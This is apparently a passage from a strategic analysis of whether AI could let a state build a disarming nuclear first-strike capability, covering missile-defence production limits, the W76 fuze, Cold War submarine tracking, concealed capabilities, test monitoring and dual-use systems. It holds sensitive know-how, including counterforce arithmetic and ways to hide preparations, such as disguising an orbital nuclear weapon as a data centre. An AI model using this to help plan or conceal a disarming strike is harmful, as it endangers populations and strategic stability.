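The time estimates depend most on the assumption that AI can help with production as much as with design. Pimpale calls this the largest technical uncertainty about the missile defences. Designing a cheap interceptor is mostly software and electronics work, but making a hundred thousand of them to a consistent standard depends on tacit knowledge.

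### Whether faster AI progress changes the estimate

Pimpale bases the scenario's mid-2030s date on AI performance in early 2026. The evaluator METR had found that the best models could finish software tasks that take a person about an hour 80% of the time. Pimpale extended the trend and expected AI to handle tasks that take a person several days in the early 2030s.

Progress has been faster than that. By December 2026 the strongest models could often finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. The software part of Pimpale's forecast may therefore come true years early. The rest is less certain, because the forecast also depends on AI that can design circuits and mechanical parts, and Pimpale considered models poor at physical reasoning.

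Starting earlier could make the buildup longer, because a state that started in 2028 would have fewer robots, fewer rockets and less spare factory capacity than one that started in 2035. It wouldn't make the buildup shorter, since Pimpale counts from the moment a state has its lead. The lead would also have to last. Pimpale puts the current American lead over China at seven months and expects one country to pull further ahead, but if neither did, the rival would have equally good AI for most of a five-year buildup.

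### What better design can't speed up

The recent American programmes give some idea of why the defences would take years to build, even for a state that could afford them. Orca was late even though Boeing had already built a similar vehicle, and Dark Eagle was delayed by its launcher rather than by the glider that makes it unusual. Golden Dome's contractors expect to test interceptors in space from 2027 to 2029, before anyone buys them in quantity.

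AI could remove some of the delay in these programmes. Translating between two satellite networks is largely a software problem, and it would not have arisen if the networks had shared a standard from the start. AI could check thousands of interfaces for this kind of mismatch before anyone built the hardware.

Production is harder to compress. If AI cut the five years that Golden Dome's interceptors need before procurement to two, a state that wanted its whole shield in five years would have three left for production. To put up 100,000 interceptors in that time, it would have to make about 33,000 a year, nearly 17 times the number of PAC-3 interceptors Lockheed hopes to make in 2030. To finish in three years, it would have to make all 100,000 in one. The smaller constellation would require about 4,200 a year under the five-year plan, which is ambitious but doesn't require an industrial explosion.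 Under the three-year plan, factories that had only just started production would have to make 12,700 in a single year.

Building a shield against one surviving submarine armed with ordinary missiles looks possible in five years, if the AI is very good and the government is willing to put the programme first. Three years looks too short unless robots have already transformed manufacturing.

The need for silos limits how cheaply and quickly the ground layer of a missile defence could be built. Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of a ground-based interceptor from about $70 million to $3 million, but its silo costs about $21 million, mostly for labour and materials that AI design would hardly affect. Building silos need not take decades, but it can still take a few years. Analysts discovered China's new silo fields under construction in 2021, and by early 2026 there were about 350 silos.

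### The slowest part sets the date

A disarming capability works only when every essential part works. If the radar satellites take four years, the interceptors five and the undersea trackers eight, the attacker has to wait eight years, and building the satellites in half the time would not shorten the wait.

Because the buildup needs every part to be ready, optimistic estimates for each part produce an even more optimistic estimate for the whole. If five essential parts each have an 80% chance of being ready within four years, and their delays are independent, the chance that all five are ready by then is about 33% (0.8^5). Real delays often have common causes, which would raise that chance, but the parts also compete for the same suppliers, which could lower it. The Congressional Budget Office warned that replacing the THAAD and Patriot interceptors used in the war with Iran could delay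 Golden Dome, according to Army Times (2026).

Pimpale points out that a stronger missile defence lets the attacker miss more targets, so a state whose undersea trackers were late could sometimes compensate by building more interceptors. A satellite constellation big enough to stop one submarine's missiles could often also stop those of another submarine in a different ocean, because different satellites would be overhead. It would fail if two submarines fired from the same area, and every extra missile that got through the orbital layer would give the ground layer up to eight more warheads to stop.

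The undersea trackers would probably take the longest to build. There is no agreed method for tracking submarines across an ocean that could be put into production, and the Navy's largest uncrewed vehicle took nearly five years from contract to first delivery. Interceptors are further along, with a schedule, a dozen companies working on them and a design that dates back to the 1980s.

Interceptors in low orbit last only about five years before the thin air at that height drags them down, so keeping 100,000 in orbit means launching 20,000 replacements every year. If the attacker finished this shield in year five and the undersea fleet in year ten, it would have to replace every interceptor while waiting for the fleet.

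## Hardware that can be seen and software that cannot

A rival with good satellites can expect to notice new interceptor factories, shipyards and launch sites. According to The Space Review, American satellites detected the Soviet Union's first Typhoon, the largest submarine ever made, while it was under construction in the late 1970s. It was not launched until September 1980. But an attacker could also improve its chances without building anything a satellite could photograph.

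Hardware gains require building new things, such as satellites, undersea sensors or interceptors, while software gains come from using existing equipment better. Better software could read satellite images faster, pick fainter signals out of noise, combine data from different sensors, guide existing missiles more accurately, plan a strike or get into a rival's networks. Photographs of every base and factory taken before and after an improvement would usually show new hardware but not better software.

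Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can digest. China parades its mobile launchers through Beijing, so engineers could easily find images to train software to recognise them. Using AI to fully analyse the data already collected would give other states no new hardware to notice, unlike filling an ocean with sensors or building a vast missile defence.

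### A new fuze in an old warhead

Some hardware is as well hidden as software because it fits inside an existing weapon. Kristensen, McKinzie and Postol (2017), in *How US nuclear force modernization is undermining strategic stability*, describe a new fuze for the W76, the most common warhead in the US arsenal. The fuze controls when the warhead explodes. The old one set off the warhead at a fixed height, so a warhead that flew slightly too far exploded beyond its target. The new one measures the warhead's altitude on the way down, estimates how far off course it is, and adjusts the height of the explosion. More of the warheads that would have overshot now explode above the target, even though they fly no more accurately than before.

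Half of W76 warheads land within about 100 metres of their aim point, which is roughly how close they must be to destroy the hardest Russian silos. With the old fuze, each warhead therefore had about a 50% chance of destroying such a silo. Kristensen and colleagues put the chance with the new fuze at 86%. Three warheads with the old fuze would have had a combined chance of 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%, which is why they describe the new fuze as tripling the force's killing power.

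The effect on a large attack is greater than those percentages suggest. Russia had 136 missiles in silos in 2017. If the United States aimed two warheads at each, and every missile worked, the old fuze would leave 34 silos intact on average (136 × 0.5²) and the new one would leave about three (136 × 0.14²). The attack would use 272 of the 506 W76 warheads then on submarines.

The basic facts about the change had been public for 20 years when Kristensen and colleagues wrote that policymakers outside the US government, and probably inside it, had "completely missed" its importance. In 1997 George Nanos, the admiral in charge of the Navy's submarine missiles, wrote that a new fuze would let the W76 meet the missile's original requirement for destroying hard targets. The Federation of American Scientists' *Small Fuze* drew attention to his statement before the Navy had received any of the new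 warheads. *Warhead “Super-Fuze” Increases Targeting Capability Of US SSBN Force* (Kristensen 2017) lists other articles from 2007, 2011 and 2014. The first delivery came in February 2009, so anyone in Moscow who read Nanos's article had 12 years' notice.

Officials made the change harder to interpret by playing it down. Britain uses the same fuze, and its defence secretary, Des Browne, denied that the fuze increased the warhead's military capability. In 2017 the US nuclear weapons agency still said that the refurbished W76 had no new military capabilities. Physics Today's *Did a warhead's refurbishment enhance its military capabilities?* (2017) compared that claim with a budget document in which the Pentagon credited the fuze with adding "an efficient hard target kill capability".

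The size of the gain is open to dispute. According to the Center for Public Integrity, Lieber and Press estimate that the fuze roughly doubled the destructive power of the submarine fleet. Kristensen and colleagues concede that Russian officers would not have been very surprised, because they already had to assume that American land-based missiles could destroy their silos. But the fuze did free the Navy's more powerful warheads for other targets, such as deep command bunkers.

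The fuze also took a long time to deploy. The US government studied the idea in 1994 and finished refurbishing the W76s in January 2019. A later programme to put similar fuzes on other warheads lost about a year because a $5 capacitor did poorly in tests. AI might have shortened the design work, but factories would still have had to make and install about 1,600 fuzes for the W76 alone.

### How the Soviet navy found out it was being followed

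*Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green, 2015) reconstructs how the United States tracked Soviet missile submarines. Early Soviet missiles had a short range, so the submarines had to cross the Atlantic to threaten American cities. SOSUS, a network of seabed microphones, could pick them up from hundreds of miles away because a layer of deep water traps sound and carries it with little loss. Computers then separated the submarine's sound from the background noise.

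SOSUS gave only a rough position for a Soviet submarine, but that was enough to send a quiet American attack submarine to intercept it. The American submarine would then follow it, sometimes for its entire patrol. If the American submarine lost contact, SOSUS and patrol aircraft could often find the Soviet one again. In 1970 alone, American submarines collided at least three times with submarines they were following. US attack submarines shadowed nearly every Yankee-class submarine that came within range of the United States, according to *Shadowing Soviet subs during the cold war* (2015).

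This was only partly a software gain, since it also depended on microphones, aircraft and submarines. The Soviet Union could count American submarines but could not tell from a photograph how well they could detect sound. Outside experts in the West misjudged this capability too. The physicist Richard Garwin called it "inconceivable" that the United States could secretly follow a whole fleet for long.

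Long and Green do not claim that an American first strike would have succeeded. Ross (2015), who reviews their article favourably in *Article Review 41*, expects critics to object to how often it relies on words such as "likely" and "could have". The evidence that the Navy often followed Soviet submarines is strong, but whether it could have sunk all of them at the same moment is much less certain.

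The advantage lasted only while Soviet submarines were noisy and patrolled the open ocean, and while the Soviets did not realise how often they were being tracked. John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, sold secrets to the Soviet Union from the late 1960s until his arrest in 1985. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, write that a spy ring revealed the tracking to the Soviets, who found ways to counter it, and that the United States took years to regain some of its advantage.

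The Soviets responded partly by keeping their submarines near home. *Article Review 145* (Holmes, 2020) explains that longer-range missiles allowed the submarines to patrol in "bastions", waters that Soviet ships and aircraft could defend. Making them quieter took longer. *The Third Battle* (Cote, 2000) finds that the US Navy kept most of its advantage until the mid-1980s, when the first truly quiet Soviet nuclear submarines entered service.

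If Walker's earliest material exposed the tracking, the Soviet Union needed more than 15 years to field those submarines. Its commanders may have understood the problem later, in which case the response took less time. Either way, the tracking continued after the Soviet Union learned of it, because it still had to design and build new submarines.

### When states hide what they can do

Most weapons still work after an opponent learns about them. Green and Long use the term "clandestine capabilities" for those that may not, such as a method of tracking submarines by their noise. Secrecy keeps such a capability useful in war but prevents it from deterring or intimidating anyone.

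Green and Long (2019) argue in *Conceal or Reveal?* that a state is more willing to reveal a capability when it has others that could replace it and doubts that the opponent will find an effective countermeasure.

After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the United States revealed that it had been listening to Soviet air defence radio. It had other ways to collect intelligence, and the Soviet air defence forces were likely to resist an expensive overhaul of their communications. But it allegedly kept quiet about CANOPY WING, an electronic warfare programme aimed at Soviet command systems, because the Soviets could probably have fixed the weakness it exploited fairly easily.

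A leading state would have good reason to hide an AI system that could find mobile launchers in existing satellite images. The state might have no substitute for the system, and a rival that knew about it could respond with netting, decoys or new routes. The theory therefore implies that states will try hardest to hide the software gains that a rival could counter most cheaply.

Hiding them has drawbacks, though. Pimpale points out that an attacker that reveals its superiority might get its rival to give in without a fight, while an attacker that keeps it secret gains nothing unless it goes to war. Strict secrecy also limits who can plan and practise with the new capability, which is a serious problem for an attack that has to work the first time. Green and Long report that players in classified war games are sometimes told only that a secret system exists and will work, which one American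 wargamer called "magic pixie dust". Holmes adds that crews who never practise with a secret weapon may use it badly.

A state can sometimes reveal what a capability does while hiding how it works. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviet Union learn that stealth aircraft were effective, but apparently fed it false information about the technology. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter stealth aircraft. An attacker could try the same with AI, but its rival might raise its alert level in response to the claim alone.

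### Perfect software with today's forces

Suppose an attacker's software could extract every useful fact from the data its sensors already collect and use its existing weapons without mistakes, but the attacker built nothing new. It would do best against targets that stay still or that existing sensors observe often:

| Target | What perfect software would add | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
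| Silos, garrisons, ports and airfields | Little, since most locations are known | Spare warheads if there are many targets |
| Mobile launchers in the field | A much smaller area to search | Any view of launchers under cover or between satellite passes |
| Submarines at sea | Longer range for existing sonar | Sensors in most of the patrol areas |
| Deep command bunkers | Better maps | Weapons that can reach them |
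| Missiles already in flight | Fewer shots wasted on decoys | Enough interceptors |

Attacking the silos alone would use up much of the US arsenal. Russia had 136 silos in 2017 and China has roughly 350 today, so aiming two warheads at each would take about 970 warheads. In 2017 the United States had about 890 warheads on submarines and 400 on land-based missiles, which would leave around 320 for all other targets. Even if every missile worked, about ten silos would survive on average. The United States has hundreds more warheads in storage, but crews would have to load them onto missiles.

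Software could help most against mobile launchers. In the Congressional Budget Office's study of radar satellites, better signal processing alone made moving vehicles much quicker to spot. Winter-Levy thinks AI could shrink an attacker's search area by orders of magnitude. It could rule out places a truck could not have reached and learn where crews usually hide, but it could not detect a truck parked in a tunnel. Crews could also change their habits, making the examples the software learned from out of date. Edward Geist, a scholar at the think tank RAND, argues that AI could improve military deception enough to offset gains in surveillance.

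The gap at sea is much larger. Going by Stefanick's example, searching a patrol area in a week would take about eight times as many attack submarines as the US Navy had in 2022. That fleet could search as quickly only if each submarine could hear targets 80 kilometres away instead of 10. If sound spreads equally in every direction, its intensity falls with the square of distance, so the software would have to detect a signal 64 times weaker. Where the surface and seabed confine the sound, the signal would be at least eight times weaker. Better processing might provide part of that improvement, but ocean noise would probably limit it to less than the full amount.

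If only one or two submarines were at sea, an attacker could try to follow them from port with its existing attack submarines and use AI to find them again when it lost contact. Software alone is therefore most dangerous to a state with a small arsenal and few submarines on patrol. Long and Green likewise expect better intelligence to matter more against smaller arsenals than it did against the Soviet Union.

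If a single Russian submarine escaped the strike, missile defence could not stop all its warheads. At their present accuracy, the 44 American interceptors against long-range missiles would stop about 24 warheads on average if each interceptor had a different target. Perfect software could raise that to 44 at most, so if the submarine fired all of its 64 or more warheads, at least 20 would get through.

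Software might add more by making other interceptors useful. In 2017 Kristensen and colleagues projected that American ships could carry 500 to 700 SM-3 Block IIA interceptors by the 2030s. They judged these practically worthless against long-range missiles, because neither the interceptors nor the radars guiding them could tell warheads from decoys. If AI solved that problem, the United States could gain a substantial defence without adding more ships. But AI could solve it only if the existing sensors recorded some difference between warheads and decoys, and rivals would have strong reason to make their decoys look like warheads.

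Winter-Levy considers cyberattacks the most plausible way for AI to threaten a rival's command system, and the hardest to assess. Even a successful attack might only delay retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may tell the captain what to do if the country has been destroyed. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, designed to trigger retaliation if an attack killed its leaders. Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground and would probably survive a direct nuclear hit even if the attacker knew their exact location.

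### What a rival could still notice

AI leaves some physical traces of its own, because training and running large models takes data centres, which are big buildings with heavy power connections. A rival could use satellite images of them to estimate how much computing power a state has. The images would be weaker evidence of how the state uses it, because a data centre that searches radar images for missile launchers looks much like one that answers customers' questions.

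Rivals can learn more about purpose from hiring and procurement. An intelligence agency that wanted AI to track launchers would need links to military networks, contracts for data and engineers with security clearances. The fuze programme left similar evidence in budget documents, official plans and articles by the people in charge. A closed state would publish less, and even the United States hides some programmes from most of its own officials.

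Spies can find out things that photographs and budgets don't show. Pimpale suspects that leading AI labs have similar capabilities largely because researchers take secrets with them when they change jobs, and expects governments to restrict this as AI becomes more important to national security. Until they do, a rival may learn of a breakthrough quickly. Software is also easier to steal than a satellite constellation, and a spy who copied it could give the rival the capability as well as a warning.

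But stolen information can be false. In the early 1980s French intelligence obtained the Farewell Dossier, which showed what Western technology the KGB was trying to steal. The United States allegedly used it to decide what false information to plant. A government that hears of a secret AI breakthrough has to consider that its rival may have planted the story.

How much early discovery helps depends on how quickly the rival can respond. Suppose new software immediately made a rival's arsenal vulnerable, and the rival learned of it two years later and needed another year to respond. The arsenal would be vulnerable for three years. If the rival instead had to spend ten years building a new class of submarine, the arsenal would be vulnerable for twelve years, and even immediate discovery would reduce that only to ten.

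## Tests and exercises that would reveal preparations

An attacker could improve its software in secret, but it would eventually have to test it with real missiles, submarines and satellites. It could run some of those tests in a laboratory or on its own roads, but others would have to take place in space or at sea, where rivals can watch.

| Trial | What the attacker needs to learn | What a rival could observe |
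|---|---|---|
| Interceptors against realistic targets | Whether they can hit warheads hidden among decoys | Launches, closed sea and airspace, flight paths, radio signals, debris |
| Tracking submarines and launchers together | Whether any target slips away over days or weeks | Ships and aircraft gathering in one area, extra radio traffic |
| Near-simultaneous strikes | Whether many missiles launch and arrive on schedule | Several launches within minutes, large closed areas |
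| Big uncrewed fleets | Whether thousands of vehicles can recharge, share contacts and avoid each other | Departures from port, support ships, underwater signals |

Interceptor tests are the hardest to hide because the target and the interceptor are both in flight, a collision leaves debris that radar can track, and states normally warn ships and aircraft to stay clear. A rival would also see the tests well before mass production, since Golden Dome's first prototypes are due to fly about three years before the government starts buying interceptors.

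A rehearsal of near-simultaneous strikes would be even more conspicuous, because early-warning satellites would detect a burst of launches that looked like the start of a war. Tracking submarines and mobile launchers is easier to practise unnoticed. Navies already follow each other's submarines in peacetime, and a truck standing in for a missile launcher looks like any other truck. But following every submarine at once would take far more vessels than usual, and some would need support ships on the surface. China has more than 510 satellites that can watch for such ships, according to a Pentagon report covered by SatNews (2025), and it already uses them to track American carrier groups.

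### Listening to missile tests

During a test flight, a missile radios measurements such as pressure, temperature and fuel flow to its engineers. Other countries can intercept these signals, which are called telemetry. *Telemetry Intelligence (TELINT) During the Cold War* (Bernard, 2016) lists what American analysts hoped to learn from Soviet telemetry, including a missile's range, accuracy and lifting power, problems in its development, and how fast the programme was moving.

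The United States needed years to become good at monitoring missile tests. It missed the first Soviet tests of intercontinental missiles and the launch of Sputnik in 1957, according to the National Security Archive (2020), a research group that publishes declassified documents. By the early 1970s, the United States had a network of ground stations, backed by ships and aircraft. The station on Shemya Island in Alaska collected signals from missiles coming down on the Kamchatka peninsula, where the Soviet Union aimed many of its long-range tests.

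Even a clear recording was hard to interpret. The CIA's *Telemetry Analysis* says that a station could usually pick up a missile's signals only while it was above the horizon, and that analysts had no key showing which channel carried which measurement. They also had to work out what each test was for. Bernard writes that no single type of sensor provided all the information they needed, so they combined telemetry with radar, infrared and optical data.

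The Soviet Union could make its tests harder to monitor by encrypting the signals. Time's *Vance and Gromyko work on the last details of an arms pact* reported that in July 1978 the Soviet Union used a complex code to hide data from warheads it was testing over the Pacific. It was then negotiating SALT II, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, with the United States, which needed test data to check Soviet compliance.

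American officials disagreed about how much the encryption mattered. CIA director Stansfield Turner wanted a total ban, but some officials thought he was exaggerating the problem, according to *U.S. Warns Russians to Stop Encoding Missile Data*, a press report in the CIA Reading Room. In December, Secretary of State Cyrus Vance told Soviet foreign minister Andrei Gromyko that what the Soviet Union had done in July would impede verification, and Gromyko did not contradict him, according to *Message From Secretary of State Vance to President Carter*. That same month, the Soviet Union encrypted data from a test of the SS-18, its heaviest missile, according to *Soviets Push Telemetry Bypass*, another report in the Reading Room.

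The treaty the two sides signed in 1979 allowed them to encrypt test telemetry except where doing so impeded verification. A US Army officer who opposed the treaty calls this a "Catch 22" in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*. A country that cannot read a signal will struggle to prove that it needed the contents. The START treaty of 1991 went further by requiring each side to hand over tapes of all the telemetry broadcast during certain tests.

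A state planning a disarming attack would have little reason to accept such rules, so its rival should expect encrypted signals. The rival could still learn when and how often the state tested, where the missiles flew and, in many cases, whether an interceptor hit its target.

### A Chinese flight around the world

On 27 July 2021 China launched a hypersonic glide vehicle, a craft that can manoeuvre through the atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound. It flew about 40,000 kilometres, roughly once around the Earth, in just over 100 minutes and came down inside China. The figures come from a Pentagon report quoted in The War Zone's *More Details On China’s Exotic Orbital Hypersonic Weapon Come To Light*.

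The public learned of the flight in October, when American intelligence sources described it to the Financial Times. Those sources put the impact within two dozen miles of the target (Bugos, 2021, *China Tested Hypersonic Capability, U.S. Says*). China had already left a public clue by announcing the 77th launch of its Long March 2C rocket in July and the 79th in August, but not the 78th (NPR, 2021, *Behind murky claim of a new hypersonic missile test*).

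The Chinese foreign ministry said that a 2021 flight was a test of a reusable spacecraft. OTH Journal's *How China projects Hypersonic Capabilities into Space* (2023) gives reasons to doubt this. The flight used a rocket poorly suited to that job and looked like a one-way trip. When China flew an experimental reusable spacecraft in September 2020, it used a different rocket, the Long March 2F, and the craft stayed in orbit for two days.

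Independent experts had much more trouble assessing a later report that the glider had released an object over the South China Sea. Marco Langbroek, who tracks military satellites, asked whether the object was a missile, a spent rocket stage or a discarded service module. The physicist Laura Grego wanted to know where the craft had taken off and landed, and whether the landing site had a runway, according to Bugos (2022), in *Chinese Hypersonic Glider Said to Fire Projectile*.

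These experts lacked the US government's sensors, so a rival state might learn more from a test than they could. But the Financial Times also reported that China's progress had surprised American intelligence, according to AFP's *China tested new space capability with hypersonic missile* (2021). A test can reveal a new weapon only after engineers have spent years developing it, and a single flight doesn't indicate how many the state intends to build.

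### RYaN and Able Archer 83

Military exercises are usually easy to see, but a rival has to decide whether they are practice or preparation for an attack. In 1968, for example, the Soviet Union used exercises as cover for moving troops into Czechoslovakia.

In the early 1980s, Soviet and allied leaders feared that accurate new American missiles would destroy most of the Soviet arsenal and that President Reagan's planned missile defences would stop the rest. The KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, started a project called RYaN, after the Russian words for nuclear missile attack, to detect preparations for a surprise strike. Its planners wanted computers to combine hundreds of signs, such as full car parks at government offices, blood drives, museums moving their collections and farmers slaughtering livestock in large numbers.

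In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which headquarters staff rehearsed the move from conventional to nuclear war. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain, later said that Moscow had feared the exercise was cover for a real attack. In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board concluded that this fear might have been genuine and that American analysts had dismissed it too confidently.

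The best evidence of alarm is that the Soviet air force put its fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany on heightened alert on 2 November, with orders to arm one squadron in each regiment. If every regiment received the same orders, at least 108 aircraft were involved. A later American intelligence report described units of another Soviet air force command, the 4th Air Army, preparing for immediate use of nuclear weapons. According to the National Security Archive (2013), the exercise had at least four new elements, which made it less routine than some accounts suggest.

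In *The War Scare That Wasn't*, the historian Simon Miles argues that Soviet leaders never thought an attack was coming. East German officers knew the exercise's script in advance, and the Czechoslovak military intelligence report covered it in barely more than a page. An East German spy at NATO headquarters saw no preparations for war. Soviet officers monitored NATO's channels for ordering nuclear strikes and believed they would recognise a real order. The Soviet alert ended on 9 November, the day the exercise moved to simulated nuclear use, when fear of a disguised attack should have been greatest.

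Miles also finds that RYaN was still a research project in 1983. The KGB and its allies didn't settle on RYaN's list of 292 indicators until 1986, and some of their intelligence officers thought the project was a waste of time.

Miles has the stronger case about what the leadership believed. Most accounts of a near-war rest on Gordievsky's recollections, and historians who use Eastern European archives have generally reached less alarming conclusions. But the KGB's archives remain largely closed, and Miles's claim that the air force alert was a routine show of readiness is harder to prove. State Department historians conclude in the National Security Archive's *Editorial Note* that the Soviet military reacted differently than it had to earlier exercises, for reasons that remain unclear.

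The same note quotes a January 1984 assessment by Jack Matlock, the White House's Soviet specialist. He thought Soviet leaders were very worried about a decisive shift in military power over the next five to ten years, but not especially about an imminent war. If he was right, they could recognise that an exercise was only an exercise and still fear the buildup behind it.

American analysts had trouble detecting the Soviet alert. Soviet units began it after dark on a Wednesday and stopped flying. The pause did not look suspicious because a weekend and a national holiday followed. Officials raised a warning only about a week later, after photographs showed armed fighter aircraft at an East German base. The report on the 4th Air Army's nuclear preparations did not arrive until 2 December.

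This suggests that a rival could miss the last few days of preparation even while watching closely. It would have a better chance of noticing the years of trials beforehand, particularly if it could compare them with earlier exercises. Soviet-bloc officers had been watching Able Archer exercises for years and had good human sources. A rival watching the first exercise of a new kind of force would have no earlier exercises to compare it with.

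### Whether simulation could replace visible trials

Simulation could greatly reduce the number of flight tests needed. Engineers relying on flight tests alone would need 59 successes in a row to be 95% confident that an interceptor works at least 95% of the time, and 299 to be equally confident that it works at least 99% of the time. With a good simulation, they could use each flight to check detailed predictions about sensors, engines and steering, and might need far fewer flights.

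Running more simulated attacks would not help if the simulation were wrong. If there is a 10% chance that engineers have misunderstood how a rival's decoys appear to an interceptor's sensors, running the same simulation a million times leaves that 10% unchanged. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that rivals have every incentive to hide such information and could alter their own missile tests to mislead AI systems that learn from those tests. An attacker therefore needs good intelligence on its rival's tests before it can skip some of its own.

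Cyberattacks raise the same difficulty. An attacker can't test its software on a rival's nuclear command network, because the test might look like the start of a first strike. It would have to build a model of the network and test on that instead, and Winter-Levy expects such models to be limited because outsiders know little about these systems.

Component tests are less conspicuous than full rehearsals. Engineers can test engines on the ground and sensors in a laboratory, and a single interceptor flight looks like ordinary missile defence work. But some faults appear only when many parts operate together. The Space Development Agency's laser links, for example, were still unproven after the satellites had reached orbit. A network of thousands of interceptors might work in small tests but then send too many interceptors after the same warhead. Simulation could catch many such mistakes, though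 probably not those caused by conditions nobody thought to include.

Ordinary commercial work could replace some trials. Radar satellite operators can practise following vehicles every day, and survey companies can learn to keep large numbers of underwater drones running for months. Such work would give an attacker experience with endurance and communications, but little practice finding a military submarine whose crew was trying to hide.

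Commercial activity is a much poorer substitute for weapons tests. No business needs to hit a small object in space at several kilometres a second while ignoring the decoys around it. Pimpale suggests that an attacker could disguise an orbital nuclear weapon as a space data centre. That might hide the satellites' purpose, but the attacker would still need to know whether the weapon could survive re-entry and land where it was aimed. If the attacker ran a flight test, observers would see an object come down from orbit at a chosen spot, which would be hard to explain as part of running a data centre. Without one, the attacker could estimate how far the weapon might miss only by simulation.

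## Civilian systems and ordinary forces that could disguise the purpose

Much of the hardware for a disarming strike also has civilian or ordinary military uses, so a rival could see most of a buildup and still misjudge its purpose. For example, a rival can photograph a satellite factory, track the satellites and record their signals without learning what their owner plans to use them for.

### Telling military technology from civilian

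*Dual Use Deception* (2023), by the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe, sorts dual-use technologies, those with both civilian and military uses, by two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell which use a state is pursuing. It depends on what the equipment looks like, whether the civilian and military versions come from the same development process, where the state deploys them and how quickly it could convert one into the other. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors who check a widely used technology may also learn unrelated secrets, so governments are reluctant to let them in.

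Vaynman and Volpe wrote about arms control, but the same two properties affect warning. A rival that cannot tell two uses apart needs inspections, and the more integrated the technology is, the less likely it is to get them. They call the worst combination a "dead zone", where states have almost never agreed on limits. Their ratings, which run to 2020, include several technologies that a disarming force would need:

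| Technology | Easy to tell from civilian versions? | Widely used? | Did states agree on limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range rockets since 1970 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Submarines | Yes | By armed forces, rarely by civilians | Yes |
| Cruise missiles | Yes | By armed forces, rarely by civilians | Yes |
| Satellites and spacecraft since 1970 | No | Yes | No |
| Drones since 2006 | No | Yes | No |

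By these ratings, a rival would recognise the attacker's missiles more easily than the satellites and drones that find targets for them.

The ratings can change. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on missiles, but Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. The Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites. American analysts could then tell them apart. Vaynman and Volpe attribute this to changes in the rockets rather than to better spy satellites.

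Spacecraft became harder to distinguish from weapons. In 1966 an American report on Soviet "bombs in orbit" judged that "it would be extremely difficult to conceal such a program". A few years later both countries were developing spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair or sabotage it. Soviet officials feared that the American Space Shuttle could drop a nuclear weapon on Moscow, and they repeatedly asked to include it in a ban on anti-satellite weapons. The Americans refused, but struggled to find a way to prove that the shuttle was harmless.

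### Imaging satellites and broadband constellations

Commercial radar satellites can already image a missile garrison, but following launchers on the road is much harder. Covering the Earth every ten minutes would take about 4,000 satellites if each radar imaged a strip 30 kilometres wide, instead of the 1,000 kilometres assumed in the earlier example. An operator could use fewer by watching only the roads near missile bases, but would still need radars that can pick out moving vehicles, enough power to run them for longer on each orbit, and a way to deliver the results in minutes.

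A rival could notice some of those changes, because a radar has to transmit. Receivers on the ground can pick up its pulses and record where and how often it takes images. If a company used much of its satellites' limited power to image forest roads in Siberia, it would have trouble showing that the images were for a commercial customer.

Commercial satellite images need no conversion for military use. The company Planet photographs most of the world's land about once a day, at roughly 3 metres per pixel. A 20-metre launcher would be about seven pixels long, and it could have driven far away by the time anyone saw the image. But a state could buy years of these images and train software on them to find where crews usually hide.

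Broadband constellations are more useful for passing on a target's position than for finding it. A launcher driving at 36 kilometres an hour moves 600 metres in a minute, so sending its position to a weapon within seconds keeps the search area small. SpaceX already sells Starshield, a military version of its Starlink service. To find launchers, such a constellation would need satellites with radar antennas and more power. The manufacturer could build these on an existing production line and launch them on the same rockets, which would save time and make them less conspicuous. A rival could easily count the launches but would need close-up images or intercepted radar pulses to tell which satellites carried radar.

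### Cables, floats and gliders

Communications cables on the seabed can also be used to detect sound. Equipment on shore sends laser pulses down an optical fibre and measures the light that scatters back. Sound stretches the fibre slightly, which changes the returning light, and scientists have used this to detect whales and ships. The equipment fits inside an ordinary cable station, where it would be hidden from satellites.

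The method works best near shore. Long-distance cables contain amplifiers that normally block the returning light, so the listening range is usually only about the first hundred kilometres. Cables also follow commercial routes, which missile submarines can avoid. A converted cable might help an attacker watch a strait beside friendly territory, but listening across a patrol area would take new cables designed for the job.

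The international Argo programme already has about 4,000 ocean-science floats spread across the world, or roughly one per 90,000 square kilometres of ocean. They drift about a kilometre down and surface every ten days to report temperature and salinity. If every float carried a microphone that could detect a submarine 10 kilometres away, together they would cover about 0.35% of the ocean. A submarine travelling at 10 kilometres an hour could be 2,400 kilometres away by the time a float reported detecting it.

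The temperature and salinity measurements are more useful, because both properties affect how sound travels through water. The data are public, and any navy can use them to improve its sonar. Gliders, which move by changing their buoyancy, can be sent to take measurements in chosen places, but at about a kilometre an hour they are too slow to follow a submarine.

A listening network would need floats with microphones, onboard processing and quick communications. Covering a patrol area of 3 million square kilometres would take at least 10,000 floats, each with a detection range of 10 kilometres. That many in one patrol area would be hard to explain as science, because the Argo research network covers every ocean with fewer than half as many.

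Vaynman and Volpe don't rate technologies that only support weapons, such as communications, but they expect most of them to be both widely used and hard to tell from their civilian versions. That seems right for an individual float but too pessimistic for a network of floats, because observers can infer a good deal about the network's purpose from its size and location.

### Warheads among the data centres

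Companies including SpaceX and Google plan to put data centres in orbit. A real one could help an attacker by searching radar images in space and sending down only the coordinates of likely launchers. It would need a data link to the radar satellites and suitable software, neither of which would look unusual to outside observers.

The fake orbital data centre that Pimpale suggests would not trigger early-warning radars until it released its nuclear warheads. Because the Outer Space Treaty bans nuclear weapons in orbit, the scheme could work only in secret, and Pimpale warns that espionage could expose it. If 1,000 people knew, and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of giving the secret away, the chance of keeping it for five years would be under 1%. If each person's yearly chance were one in ten thousand, the chance of keeping the secret would be about 61%, so secrecy would depend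 heavily on how well the state could screen and watch its own people.

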